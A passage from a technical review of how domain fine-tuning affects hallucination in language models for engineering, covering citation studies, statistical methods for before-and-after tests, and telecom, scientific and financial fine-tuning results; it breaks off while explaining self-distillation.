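Each model's score in a single category is based on 40 answers, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. If a model's score on constraint checks rose from 50% to 60% after fine-tuning, the model might not have improved at all.

### Invented references in structural engineering

Neither benchmark shows whether models hallucinate more about engineering than about other subjects. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compares four fields using the same prompts. Naser asked ten commercially available models to list references on 25 or 26 topics in each field, such as fatigue in welded steel connections. He asked for "seminal" papers in some prompts and recent ones in others, and each model answered every prompt three times.

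A program then searched three databases of scholarly papers for each of the 69,557 citations. It scored the best match from 0 to 100, weighting the title at 60% and the authors and year at 20% each. Naser counted every citation that scored below 80 as hallucinated.

| Field | Citations without a close match |
|---|---|
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
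| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |

Naser attributes this to AI researchers posting their papers openly online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals that contribute less to training data. This fits the theory that models hallucinate about facts that are rare in their training data. The effect of publication date also fits, since 74.1% of the citations generated for requests for recent papers had no close match, compared with 55.0% for seminal papers.

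The 50.1% rate for structural engineering probably counts many real papers as hallucinated. Of all the citations that Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, a range he labels "probable real". A model with web search checked 75 citations from that range and classified 71 as genuine papers. Counting the whole range as real lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to about 17%. If the same proportion applied in every field, the rate would be about 21% in structural engineering, still nearly twice the 11% in language processing and AI, but the true level is uncertain.

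Another problem is that the overall figure of 41.7% may understate the error rate when models cite from memory. The rates for recent and seminal papers are both well above 41.7%, which is impossible if the overall figure is an average of the two. It probably also includes prompts in which models picked five papers from a supplied list. A model can copy those references without recalling anything, which would lower the overall rate.

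The prompts also encouraged guessing. They required each model to list at least eight papers but to cite only those it was confident existed. A model that could confidently identify only three could not do both. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the hallucinations, because the 3,030 control responses contained none. But the control prompt forbade citations, so this result shows only that the models followed that instruction.

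The models were small and mid-sized, without search, and their hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate is calculated per citation given, which favours a model that gives fewer. GPT-5-mini produced 3,555 citations, while the older GPT-4o-mini produced 7,824 from the same prompts, with a rate of 45.3%. GPT-5-mini's lower rate may come partly from leaving out doubtful papers, a form of abstention.

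Of the citations that a model gave in at least two of its three answers to the same prompt, 88.9% had a close match, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Invented references tend to change from run to run, so a single run records only one of many possible sets of errors.

### Running a before-and-after test

The fine-tuned model should be compared with the exact model it started from, using the same questions, prompts, output limits and sampling settings. If only the fine-tuned model is told to be careful, the test measures the effect of that instruction as well as the training. It helps to test both models twice, with and without telling them they may decline to answer, because engineers will use the model both ways.

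The choice of questions determines what kind of improvement the test can detect.

| Source of the questions | What they test |
|---|---|
| Documents in the training set | Whether the model learned the material |
| Documents from the same field, kept out of training | Whether the benefit extends to material it has not seen |
| Later editions of the training documents | Whether it gives superseded values as current ones |
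| Problems with a necessary input missing | Whether it abstains |

Developers should split the material into training and test sets by document rather than by question. If one question about a clause is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can answer correctly by remembering the clause. Standards also quote each other, so developers still need to search for passages that appear in both sets. To test on later editions, a developer could train a model on NASA's 2012 corrosion standard and then ask which environment classes the current edition defines. A list that omits the newer crew-compartment class would count as a hallucination, but an abstention would not.

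Published questions can leak into training data, so Artificial Analysis compares scores on the public and private parts of its benchmark. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the average difference was 0.2 points, so leakage does not seem to have distorted those results. A firm that writes its own questions can keep them all private.

Graders should settle the tolerances and the rules for partial answers before they see any output. Then they should grade the answers from both models in random order, with the model names hidden. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, and graders can use the style to tell which model wrote an answer, so it is safer to copy the final value or conclusion into a standard form first. Two graders should mark at least a sample independently and report how often they agree. If a language model does the grading, engineers need to check a sample of its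 decisions, particularly on units and tolerances.

A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and using "several seeds" can mean two things. Changing the seed when the model generates an answer shows how much its answers vary. Changing it during training, by repeating the fine-tuning with the examples in a different order, shows how much the outcome depends on chance. Testing one trained model is enough to decide whether to use it, but a claim that a training method reduces hallucination requires testing several models trained with different seeds.

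Variation between runs matters more on small tests. Jackson and colleagues repeated their 6,000-question test ten times on some models and found a standard deviation below 0.005, which is probably half a point on the 100-point scale. With 200 similar questions, the standard deviation would be about 5.5 (√30) times as large, or nearly 3 points.

### Comparing the two sets of answers

Because both models answer the same questions, a developer can compare them question by question. McNemar's test does this using only the questions on which the outcome changed. Let F be the number of fixed errors, where only the old model hallucinated, and N the number of new errors, where only the new model did. If training made no difference, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

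(F − N)²/(F + N)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When few answers change, an exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probability directly. Chowdhury and colleagues used this version when they gave GPT-5.4 verified network data, which corrected 11 answers and made no correct answers wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all 11 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001.

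Suppose a model hallucinates on 100 of 1,000 questions before training and on 70 afterwards, with 40 questions in both groups. Training then fixed 60 errors and introduced 30, so the statistic is 30²/90 = 10, and the probability of a difference at least this large by chance is about 0.002. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives a statistic of 5.8 and a probability of 0.016.

Although the total number of errors fell, the new model makes 30 errors that the old one did not. Engineers who have learned to trust the old model on those questions may not check the new model's answers. A developer should read these 30 answers individually, since one dangerous new error could matter more than several harmless ones that training removed.

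McNemar's test applies directly when the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, but not when it is a share of attempted questions, because the two models may attempt different ones. For that rate, a developer can draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between the models. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference could vary. The same method handles several runs per question, as long as all the runs for a question stay together, because repeated answers to one question can't be counted as answers to separate questions.

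### How many questions are enough

The number of questions depends mostly on the size of the improvement. If the two models answer separate sets of questions, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the hallucination rates before and after. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For a fall from 10% to 7%, this is

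7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0651)/0.03² ≈ 1,350

questions per group. With 200 questions per group, the size of PS-HalluBench, the test would detect this fall only about one time in five.

Using the same questions for both models can reduce the number considerably. If d is the share of questions on which the outcome changes and δ is the fall in the rate, the number needed is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))²/δ²

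For the same fall from 10% to 7%, the answer depends on how many errors the two models share.

| Shared errors per 1,000 questions | Fixed errors | New errors | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (what chance would produce) | 93 | 63 | about 1,360 |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | about 780 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | about 430 |

A fine-tuned model usually shares many errors with the model it came from, so pairing should help. The developer can estimate d from a small pilot test.

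These figures assume that the questions are independent, which is doubtful if many come from the same document. With 45 questions from each of 30 standards and a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same standard, the usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + 44 × 0.05 = 3.2. The 1,350 questions then give about as much information as 420 independent ones. Taking a few questions from each of many documents is better.

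Large improvements are much easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% takes only about 80 questions per group, so a small benchmark is enough to identify a training method that works very well. A structural check would require low hallucination rates, and at those rates detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 questions per group. A model that makes no errors on 300 questions could still have a hallucination rate of 1%.

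## What training on standards and technical literature has done to hallucination

Domain fine-tuning has raised scores on engineering question sets, sometimes by a wide margin. Most of those tests measure how often a model answers correctly. The studies that checked for fabrication when tuned models wrote more freely found little or no benefit, and one found severe harm.

### Gains in telecommunications

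The best evidence for domain fine-tuning comes from telecommunications, where the standards are public, long and precise. Most come from 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Tele-LLMs, an early series, are general models with continued pretraining on telecom text. In *MM-Telco*, Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe them as better than general-purpose models on telecom tasks, with limited loss of general knowledge.

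Kumar and colleagues also tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on material from 3GPP's Release 17 and report a significant gain. Their test questions come from the same release, so the gain mainly shows that the model learned that material. They note that general models often mix up 3GPP releases. Training on Release 17 alone cannot fix that, because it does not teach a model which Release 17 facts a later release has replaced.

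Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a larger and better documented gain in *TelecomGPT-R1*. They applied SFT with LoRA to three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, using 92,380 examples built from 3GPP documents, question banks, textbooks, source code and network fault records. Each example has a question, a worked explanation and a checked answer. They then applied reinforcement learning with 12,500 prompts, scoring the model's answers automatically. They tested the models on seven public benchmarks that the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, collects in a leaderboard. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

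| Benchmark | Task | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP-TSG | Name the 3GPP working group responsible | 45.3 | 72.0 | 84.2 |
| ORANBench | Answer questions on open radio networks | 76.4 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| srsRANBench | Answer questions on radio source code | 79.2 | 84.7 | 91.3 |
| TeleLogs | Find the cause of a network fault | 52.4 | 64.8 | 99.0 |
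| TeleMath | Solve wireless engineering calculations | 29.8 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| TeleQnA | Answer general telecom questions | 81.3 | 85.4 | 91.2 |
| TeleTables | Look up values in the tables of standards | 84.9 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| Mean | | 64.2 | 80.5 | 89.6 |

If the model always answers, these accuracy scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 36% of questions to about 10%. AA-Omniscience defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, so under the same assumption its rate would be 100% both before and after training. None of the seven benchmarks gives credit for abstaining, so they cannot show whether the model has become more or less willing to guess.

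It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from new knowledge. SFT raised the score on general telecom questions by only 4 points, the smallest gain in the table, although learning missing facts ought to help there. The largest gain, 48 points, was in calculation. Qwen3.5's starting score there was oddly low, since Google's older Gemma 3, also with 27 billion parameters, got 40.7%. Some of Qwen's answers may have exceeded the length limit or missed the required format, and fine-tuning can correct both without teaching the model any engineering.

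The experiments with less data support this. For the 9-billion-parameter model, SFT on the full training set raised the mean score from 53.7% to 77.1%. Training on just 1% of the set, 924 examples, raised it to 61.8%, about a third of the full gain. So few examples can hardly teach a model a field, but they could teach it how to use what it already knows, which is what Lambert expects from light training recipes. The other two-thirds of the gain needed the rest of the data, so coverage of the field mattered too.

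Wang and colleagues report that their model scored 14 points higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and almost 4 points higher than an in-house model from AT&T. But they tested their own models on an easier version of the table look-up test. Without that test, their model leads Gemini by about 10 points and ties the AT&T model at 90%. They also removed training questions only when the question and answer both exactly matched those in the test, so reworded versions may remain.

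When they trained the model on a single kind of material, such as protocols, it improved on that kind, but some of its other skills stayed the same or got worse. Training on a mix of all the kinds largely removed the losses.

Good training examples are also hard to get. Wang and colleagues asked strong models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to explain why a particular working group is responsible for a standard. Although the models were given detailed instructions and the right answer, they produced a valid explanation for only about half of the questions, mostly because they confused which group owns which document. The researchers then identified the missing fact behind each failure, added it to the prompt and tried again until every question had at least one valid explanation. Without those checks, fluent but false explanations would have gone into the training set.

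### Other fields and weaker evidence

Reports from other branches of engineering are older and less detailed. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026) cites two models built from Llama 2 in 2023. ChipNeMo, Nvidia's model for chip design, beat the Llama 2 models it came from by around 20% in accuracy on chip-design tasks. TrafficSafetyGPT, a model for transport safety, beat ChatGPT on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

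Neither result is a hallucination rate, and the second is very weak evidence of accuracy. A 30-word answer that gets only the clause number wrong still matches the reference on the other 29 words. Fine-tuning on a field's documents teaches a model the field's wording very effectively, so it can raise these scores whether or not the model's answers become more accurate.

Some domain benchmarks do not test fine-tuning. The aerospace manufacturing test described earlier compared only existing models, and so did *TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the equipment maker ZTE. It gave eight general-purpose models 22,678 questions, many from product manuals and the records of live networks. The best model found the root cause of a fault in 71.5% of cases but produced the correct repair plan in only 4.7%. A different model had the highest score for repair plans, 30.7%.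 In one example, some models invented commands even though the prompt listed the 23 tools they could use.

The repair scores may be too low, because the researchers required an exact match with the reference, so a workable plan in another form would fail. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the models lack product knowledge because pretraining included few vendor manuals. That is a reason to try domain fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that it works on this benchmark.

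### Scientific models compared with their general-purpose originals

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher et al., 2026) presents SciFactCheck, the most direct test of whether technical literature makes a model more truthful. The test has 2,500 prompts, 500 in each of five domains, including engineering. Each prompt names a topic, usually taken from a highly cited survey paper. The model writes a paragraph of about 200 words from memory, then lists supporting references. The researchers tested 18 models and compared each of the seven that had extra training on scientific text with a general-purpose counterpart.

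Software split each paragraph into separate claims and looked for evidence for each one. OpenFActScore searched the survey paper that supplied the topic, while VeriScore searched the web and was limited by cost to eight models. A third measure, CiteVal, looked up the references in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. The researchers also scored how assertive the wording was, and measured the model's internal confidence by the average log probability it assigned to the tokens it wrote.

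| Measure | Median, general models | Median, scientific models | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by the survey (OpenFActScore) | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Claims supported by web search (VeriScore) | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| Valid references (CiteVal) | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.22 |
| Assertive wording, on a scale of 1 to 6 | 4.837 | 4.869 | 0.15 |
| Internal confidence (log probability) | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |

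The scientific models did worse on both measures of support and on references, and their wording was slightly more assertive. All the differences are statistically significant, but with 2,500 answers from each model, even a tiny difference would be. The effect size is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. At an effect size of 0.15, a random answer from a general model would score better than a random answer from a scientific one about 54% of the time, if the scores followed a normal curve.

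The group medians also include two Llama 2 chat models that are not the direct counterpart of any scientific model, so the seven pairs give a cleaner comparison.

| General model → scientific model | Extra training | Claims supported by the survey (median) | Valid references (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM-7B | Continued pretraining and SFT | 0.684 → 0.600 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM-14B | Continued pretraining and SFT | 0.690 → 0.615 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
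| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | Continued pretraining and SFT | 0.706 → 0.630 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base-32B | Continued pretraining and SFT | 0.680 → 0.625 | 0.373 → 0.231 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar-8B | SFT | 0.683 → 0.650 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu-7B | SFT | 0.647 → 0.651 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu-70B | SFT | 0.682 → 0.684 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

Support from the survey fell in five pairs and did not change significantly in the two SciTulu pairs. All four models with continued pretraining lost between 0.055 and 0.084, while the models with SFT alone lost at most 0.033. Continued pretraining may do more damage, but the models come from only four projects, which also differed in their documents, data mixtures and starting models, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not control for these differences. Most of the general models in these pairs are finished chat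 models, so training on papers may have undone some of their developers' later tuning.

### Length and missing references affect the scores

VeriScore covers only three of the pairs. The score rose for OpenScholar, fell for SciLitLLM-7B and hardly moved for SciTulu-70B. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that OpenScholar gained because its developers designed it to work with retrieved documents. A simpler explanation for all three results is that the models wrote answers of different lengths.

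VeriScore rewards an answer for having a high share of supported claims and also for having enough of them, with 19 as the target. If an answer makes n claims and a share p of them has support, its score is

2pn/(n + 19)

as long as no more than 19 claims have support. At the same p, an answer with fewer claims therefore scores lower. Working backwards from the average score and the average number of claims gives a rough estimate of p for each model.

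| General model → scientific model | Claims per answer | Mean VeriScore | Estimated share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar-8B | 17.8 → 19.2 | 0.604 → 0.629 | 62% → 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM-7B | 17.1 → 14.4 | 0.594 → 0.549 | 63% → 64% |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu-70B | 17.6 → 17.3 | 0.662 → 0.653 | 69% → 69% |

On this estimate, scientific training barely changed the share of supported claims in any of the three pairs. The scores changed because the models wrote different amounts.

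The reference scores have a similar problem, because a model that invents references can score higher than one that doesn't. CiteVal combines the share of listed references that exist with coverage, which is the number of real references, counted up to five, divided by five. A model that lists two references, both real, has a share of 1 and coverage of 2/5, which combine to a score of 0.57. A model that lists five references, two of them invented, has a share and coverage of 3/5 each, so it scores 0.60.

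Most of the scientific models listed fewer references than their partners. SciTulu-70B gave 2.1 per topic, compared with 5.1 for its partner. S1-Base-32B gave none for 304 of the 2,500 topics, while its partner gave none for 3. SciTulu-7B often just copied the two example references from the prompt. The fall in valid references appears in all seven pairs, making it the most consistent result in the study, but it combines invented references with missing ones, which an engineer would much prefer.

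Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific models sound more certain while being less certain internally, but both differences are small. The difference in wording is 0.03 on a six-point scale, and the difference in internal confidence corresponds to a typical token probability of 86% instead of 88%. Internal confidence fell in the four pairs of small models and rose in the three pairs of larger ones. Only two of the seven scientific models, S1-Base-8B and SciTulu-7B, were both more assertive and less confident than the models they were paired with.

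### How far the result applies to engineering

Abu Ahmad and colleagues report that factual reliability declined in every domain, but they do not give engineering scores for the individual pairs. They had people with degrees in each field check a sample of claims. The 200 engineering claims covered ten topics in materials science, such as duplex stainless steels and flexible electronics.

Both engineering judges considered a claim specific enough to check in only 102 cases. They disagreed, for example, on whether anyone could check that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings, since the claim does not say superior to what. In 72% of the 102 cases, they agreed on whether the evidence supported the claim. Cohen's kappa was 0.39, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

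VeriScore agreed with the engineering judges on 72% of claims, with a kappa of 0.40. OpenFActScore agreed on 58%, with a kappa of −0.02, which is no better than chance. One likely reason is that a survey paper leaves out many true facts about its subject, so a correct yield stress for a duplex steel would count as unsupported if it wasn't in the survey.

The evidence of decline in engineering is therefore thin. The engineering judges' verdicts do not support OpenFActScore, the measure that fell in five of the seven pairs. VeriScore agrees better with the judges, though they saw its search results while they worked, which probably raised the agreement. It covers three pairs and shows almost no change after adjusting for length. The judges also checked claims only from GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar, neither of which has a scientific version in the study.

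The topic affected VeriScore results more than training did. Scores on the sampled engineering topics ranged from 0.86 or higher for duplex stainless steels to about 0.3 for two kinds of high-entropy alloy, a much newer class of metal. The researchers chose topics from the two extremes, so the typical gap is smaller, but the direction of the difference fits the theory that models hallucinate more about facts that are rare in their training data.

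Even on this more forgiving reading, SciFactCheck provides no evidence that training on technical literature makes a model more truthful. SciLitLLM was trained on 73,000 textbooks and 625,000 journal articles, and S1-Base on 170 million papers, but they explained scientific topics no more accurately than the models they started from. However, none of the disclosed training sets includes a collection of engineering standards, and a model trained on the exact clauses it must quote might do better.

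### Teaching a model new function names

Porwal and colleagues tested whether a model learns facts it has never seen, using the documentation of Lamini, a software library that was new at the time. The facts are function names and what the functions do, which resemble the part numbers and clause numbers in engineering documents. They trained Llama 2 7B on 1,260 question-and-answer pairs for four passes, using a memory-saving form of LoRA.

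GPT-4 graded the tuned model's answers to 140 test questions and marked about 82% correct. But the test questions closely resembled the training questions, and the grading compared each answer with the nearest training answer as well as the reference. Nearly half of the answers marked correct also contained details that the reference did not mention. Those details could not be checked against the reference, so some may have been false. The model's answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the references.

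Some of the wrong answers were plain hallucinations. When the researchers asked whether Lamini, which works mainly with text, could effectively process audio and video, the model answered that Lamini could and that its engine could train on both. The reference answer was that video would probably need additional tools.

Porwal and colleagues then tested 39 function names in a series of steps, keeping only the names that passed each step. The function's purpose was easy to guess from 23 of the names, such as "cancel_job", but hard to guess from the other 16, such as "improve" and "test_cache".

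| Step | Guessable names | Uncommon names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the function does | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
| Name the function for a given task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick the right name from five similar ones | 1 of 9 | – |
| Recognise a similar function in another product | 0 of 1 | – |

The researchers report this as 0% retrieval of uncommon names, but they calculated that figure from only three names because the model had already failed on the other 13. The first row is stronger evidence. The model could describe 87% of the functions with guessable names but only 19% of the others, so it seems to have worked out most of its descriptions from the names. The third row also supports this, since the model chose correctly from five options only one time in nine, which is worse than the one in five expected from random guessing.

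A model with this weakness could pass many engineering tests. A steel section's designation often includes its depth and weight per metre, so a model can give both correctly without having learned anything about that section. It cannot read the second moment of area from the designation, which was the value that failed the beam in the earlier example.

The study is limited by its small model, which dates from 2023, and its tiny training set. Porwal and colleagues did not give the same tests to the untuned model, so they cannot say whether tuning raised or lowered its hallucination rate. The untuned model also wrote the reference descriptions of the functions by summarising the relevant documentation in its prompt, so some of them may contain errors.

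### Invented amounts in financial summaries

The clearest case of fine-tuning causing hallucination comes from finance. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained Mistral 7B, a small open chat model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. They then made a second version by adding 500 questions on financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises. The original model and both fine-tuned versions summarised the same 240 texts, a third of which came from real company filings.

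Half of the texts contained no amounts of money, so any amount in their summaries was invented. This makes that half the most reliable part of the experiment.

| Model | Summaries with an invented amount, when the text had none |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.8% |
| After training on financial writing | 96.7% |
| After adding concepts and calculations | 90.0% |

In one text, Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown by 142%. The original model repeated the figure correctly. The first tuned model gave the company's revenue as 1.3 billion dollars, its growth as 13% and its operating cash flow as 1,038 million dollars. None of these figures is in the text, and the growth rate is less than a tenth of the true one.

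The tuned models repeated the same phrases whatever the text was about. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the first model's summaries, and 1,011 million dollars appeared in half of the second's. The models seem to have learned that a financial summary contains certain figures, and they made faithfulness errors by supplying those figures from memory when the text had none.

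Across all 240 texts, Li and Liu report that the share of summaries with invented amounts rose from 5.4% to 82.5% after the first round of training and to 90.8% after the second. (Their abstract gives the last figure as 98%, which their tables do not support.) Their conclusion that practice in calculation makes hallucination worse is less secure. In texts without amounts, the rate fell slightly with the calculation exercises. In texts with amounts, the software sometimes counted a correctly copied figure as invented. It flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of real filings that contained amounts, and Li and Liu found on inspection that these were not genuine hallucinations.

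To test whether the amount of training was the cause, they trained a third version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It invented amounts less often, in 64.6% of summaries. But it often repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit, which left less room for invented amounts.

A version of the model trained only on the calculation exercises came within 1% of the right result on 16 of 50 problems, while the original model did so on none. So a model can get better at calculating without learning to recognize when it has too little information to state a number.

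An engineering firm could easily repeat this mistake. Inspection reports and calculation sheets have standard contents, such as a steel grade, a design load and a safety factor. If a firm trained a model on a thousand such reports, the model might learn to always state a yield strength, and so give 275 MPa for a structure whose steel nobody has tested. Nobody appears to have measured the rate in engineering, and it could be much lower than in the finance result, which comes from one small model and a narrow set of synthetic examples.

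### Why the favourable and unfavourable results can both be true

The studies asked their models to do different things, and they counted different mistakes.

| Study | What the model produces | Can an unrequested false detail lower the score? | Comparison with the untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | An option, a label or a number | Rarely | Accuracy up by 25 points |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | A paragraph with references | Yes | Unchanged or slightly worse |
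| Porwal and colleagues | A short answer | Only if it contradicts the reference | None |
| Li and Liu | A summary of a text | Yes | Far more invented amounts |

A model can get better at questions with a single short answer and worse at writing paragraphs or summaries. Such questions test whether the model can produce the answer, while longer writing also requires it to select what to mention. Most of the invented details in the finance study were ones that nobody had asked for.

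Li and Liu observed this in one model. On a five-point scale, training on financial writing raised its score for listing the key points of a text from 3.8 to 4.9, and for listing risk factors from 3.6 to 4.4. Its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, which a test of the lists alone would have missed. There were only ten texts per task, but the fall is large.

The training material also differed. TelecomGPT-R1 learned from questions with checked answers, in much the same form as the test questions, and its developers corrected the explanations before using them. The scientific models learned mostly from papers and general instructions, and the finance model from examples of professional style. These differences could explain some of the disagreement even if every study had used the same test. Abu Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier research in which training a model on facts new to it made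 it hallucinate more. TelecomGPT-R1's training questions may have contained fewer such facts, or its reinforcement learning may have offset their effect.

None of these studies gave an engineering model both kinds of test. TelecomGPT-R1 and the Qwen3.5 models it came from are open, so anyone can ask them for the cause of a network fault after deleting the measurement that identifies it, or for a summary of a log that contains no signal strengths. If the tuned model gives a cause or a signal strength more often than the original does, its training has made it worse at recognising missing data, even though it answers 25 more questions in every hundred correctly when the data are there.

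## Why learning new facts can cause hallucination, and how to limit it

Fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it can make it give wrong answers to other questions, including ones it used to answer correctly. This may be one reason the scientific models in SciFactCheck were no more accurate than the general models they came from. Training a model on a standard could likewise make its other answers less accurate, as well as adding the standard's contents.

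Most experiments on this effect count a wrong answer after fine-tuning as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before. This is forgetting, which is narrower than hallucination in general because it excludes invented answers to questions the model could never answer.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Researchers first need to find out which facts are new to a model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, do this with SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). For each question, they build ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen similar questions with their answers. The model responds to each prompt with one greedy answer, in which it always picks the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks tokens partly by chance.

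Suppose a firm applies the procedure to four clauses of a steel design standard. The counts below are made up.

| What the clause gives | Greedy answers right, of 10 | Sampled answers right, of 160 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness of structural steel | 10 | 159 | HighlyKnown (greedy answers always right) |
| Deflection limit for a floor beam | 6 | 88 | MaybeKnown (greedy answers sometimes right) |
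| Edge distance for bolts in slotted holes | 0 | 9 | WeaklyKnown (only sampled answers ever right) |
| A strength factor from the latest amendment | 0 | 0 | Unknown (no answer right) |

At 170 answers per question, sorting 20,000 questions requires 3.4 million answers. The categories describe one model's knowledge, so the firm would have to repeat the sorting for a different model.

Lucky guesses are a bigger problem in engineering than in general knowledge, because the factors in standards often take one of a few round values. If a model picks at random among five values, and its ten greedy answers are independent, it will get at least one right 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). SLiCK would then classify the fact as MaybeKnown, even though the model was right only by chance.

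The categories are also noisy. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, sorted the same facts twice with an unchanged model, and 22% of the MaybeKnown facts changed category. Only 9% of the HighlyKnown facts did, and none of those fell below MaybeKnown.

### The experiment that found the effect

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on 6,142 short questions about facts such as where a place is or who someone married. They kept the number of questions fixed and varied the share that were Unknown. The test questions were about different people, places and works, so the training answers could not help. A drop in accuracy would therefore mean that the model had become worse at using facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

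The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half of the training questions were Unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, after the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. Further training until it had learned all the facts lowered accuracy to 38.8%. Both figures are low because about a third of the test facts were Unknown to the model from the start. When every training question was Unknown, long training reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts from 95.6% to 55.8%.

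The loss was roughly proportional to the number of Unknown facts learned. A straight-line fit gives

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the numbers of known and Unknown training facts that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. The fit explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half of the training set is Unknown, learning all of it costs 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.2 points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set, though less steeply. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for example, could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

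To test whether the Unknown facts caused the decline, Gekhman and colleagues removed them and trained on the rest. This made almost no difference after short training but prevented most of the decline after long training. Unknown facts therefore seem to do little harm until the model learns them.

In another version, the researchers kept the Unknown questions but replaced their answers with "I don't know". The results after long training, as shares of all test questions, were as follows.

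| Answers given for Unknown training questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds, but the model also gave four fewer right answers per hundred questions. A model trained this way does not learn the new facts, so the method does not help a firm that wants its model to learn a standard.

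Training on only the best-known facts gave a lower test accuracy (40.5%) than training on only MaybeKnown facts (43.6%). Most of the difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, so training on half-known facts seems to help a model recall other half-known facts.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to teach a model new facts without increasing hallucination. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts.

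During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. It then started to learn the Unknown facts, and accuracy fell by about 15 points, levelling off only when it had learned nearly all of them. When the researchers left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

They then compared several ways of restricting the training.

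| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT of feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| SFT of attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

A language model alternates attention layers, which carry information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of its factual knowledge. Freezing the feed-forward layers and training only the attention layers preserved the facts the model already knew, but it learned almost none of the new ones. This method could suit a firm that only wants a model to follow its report format, but it may not work on larger models. In tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention matrices did not prevent forgetting, and the researchers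 had to restrict training to one type of attention matrix.

LoRA recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. Penalties on changes to the model's parameters did no better. Self-distillation came much closer to solving the problem by penalising changes to the model's output instead.

In self-distillation, the model being trained (the student) learns from the training answers while staying close to a frozen earlier copy of itself (the teacher). Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

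L = L_task + λ × L_distill

The first term, L_task, is the usual next-token loss, which falls as the student gives the training answer a higher probability. The second term measures how far the student's predictions have moved from the teacher's:

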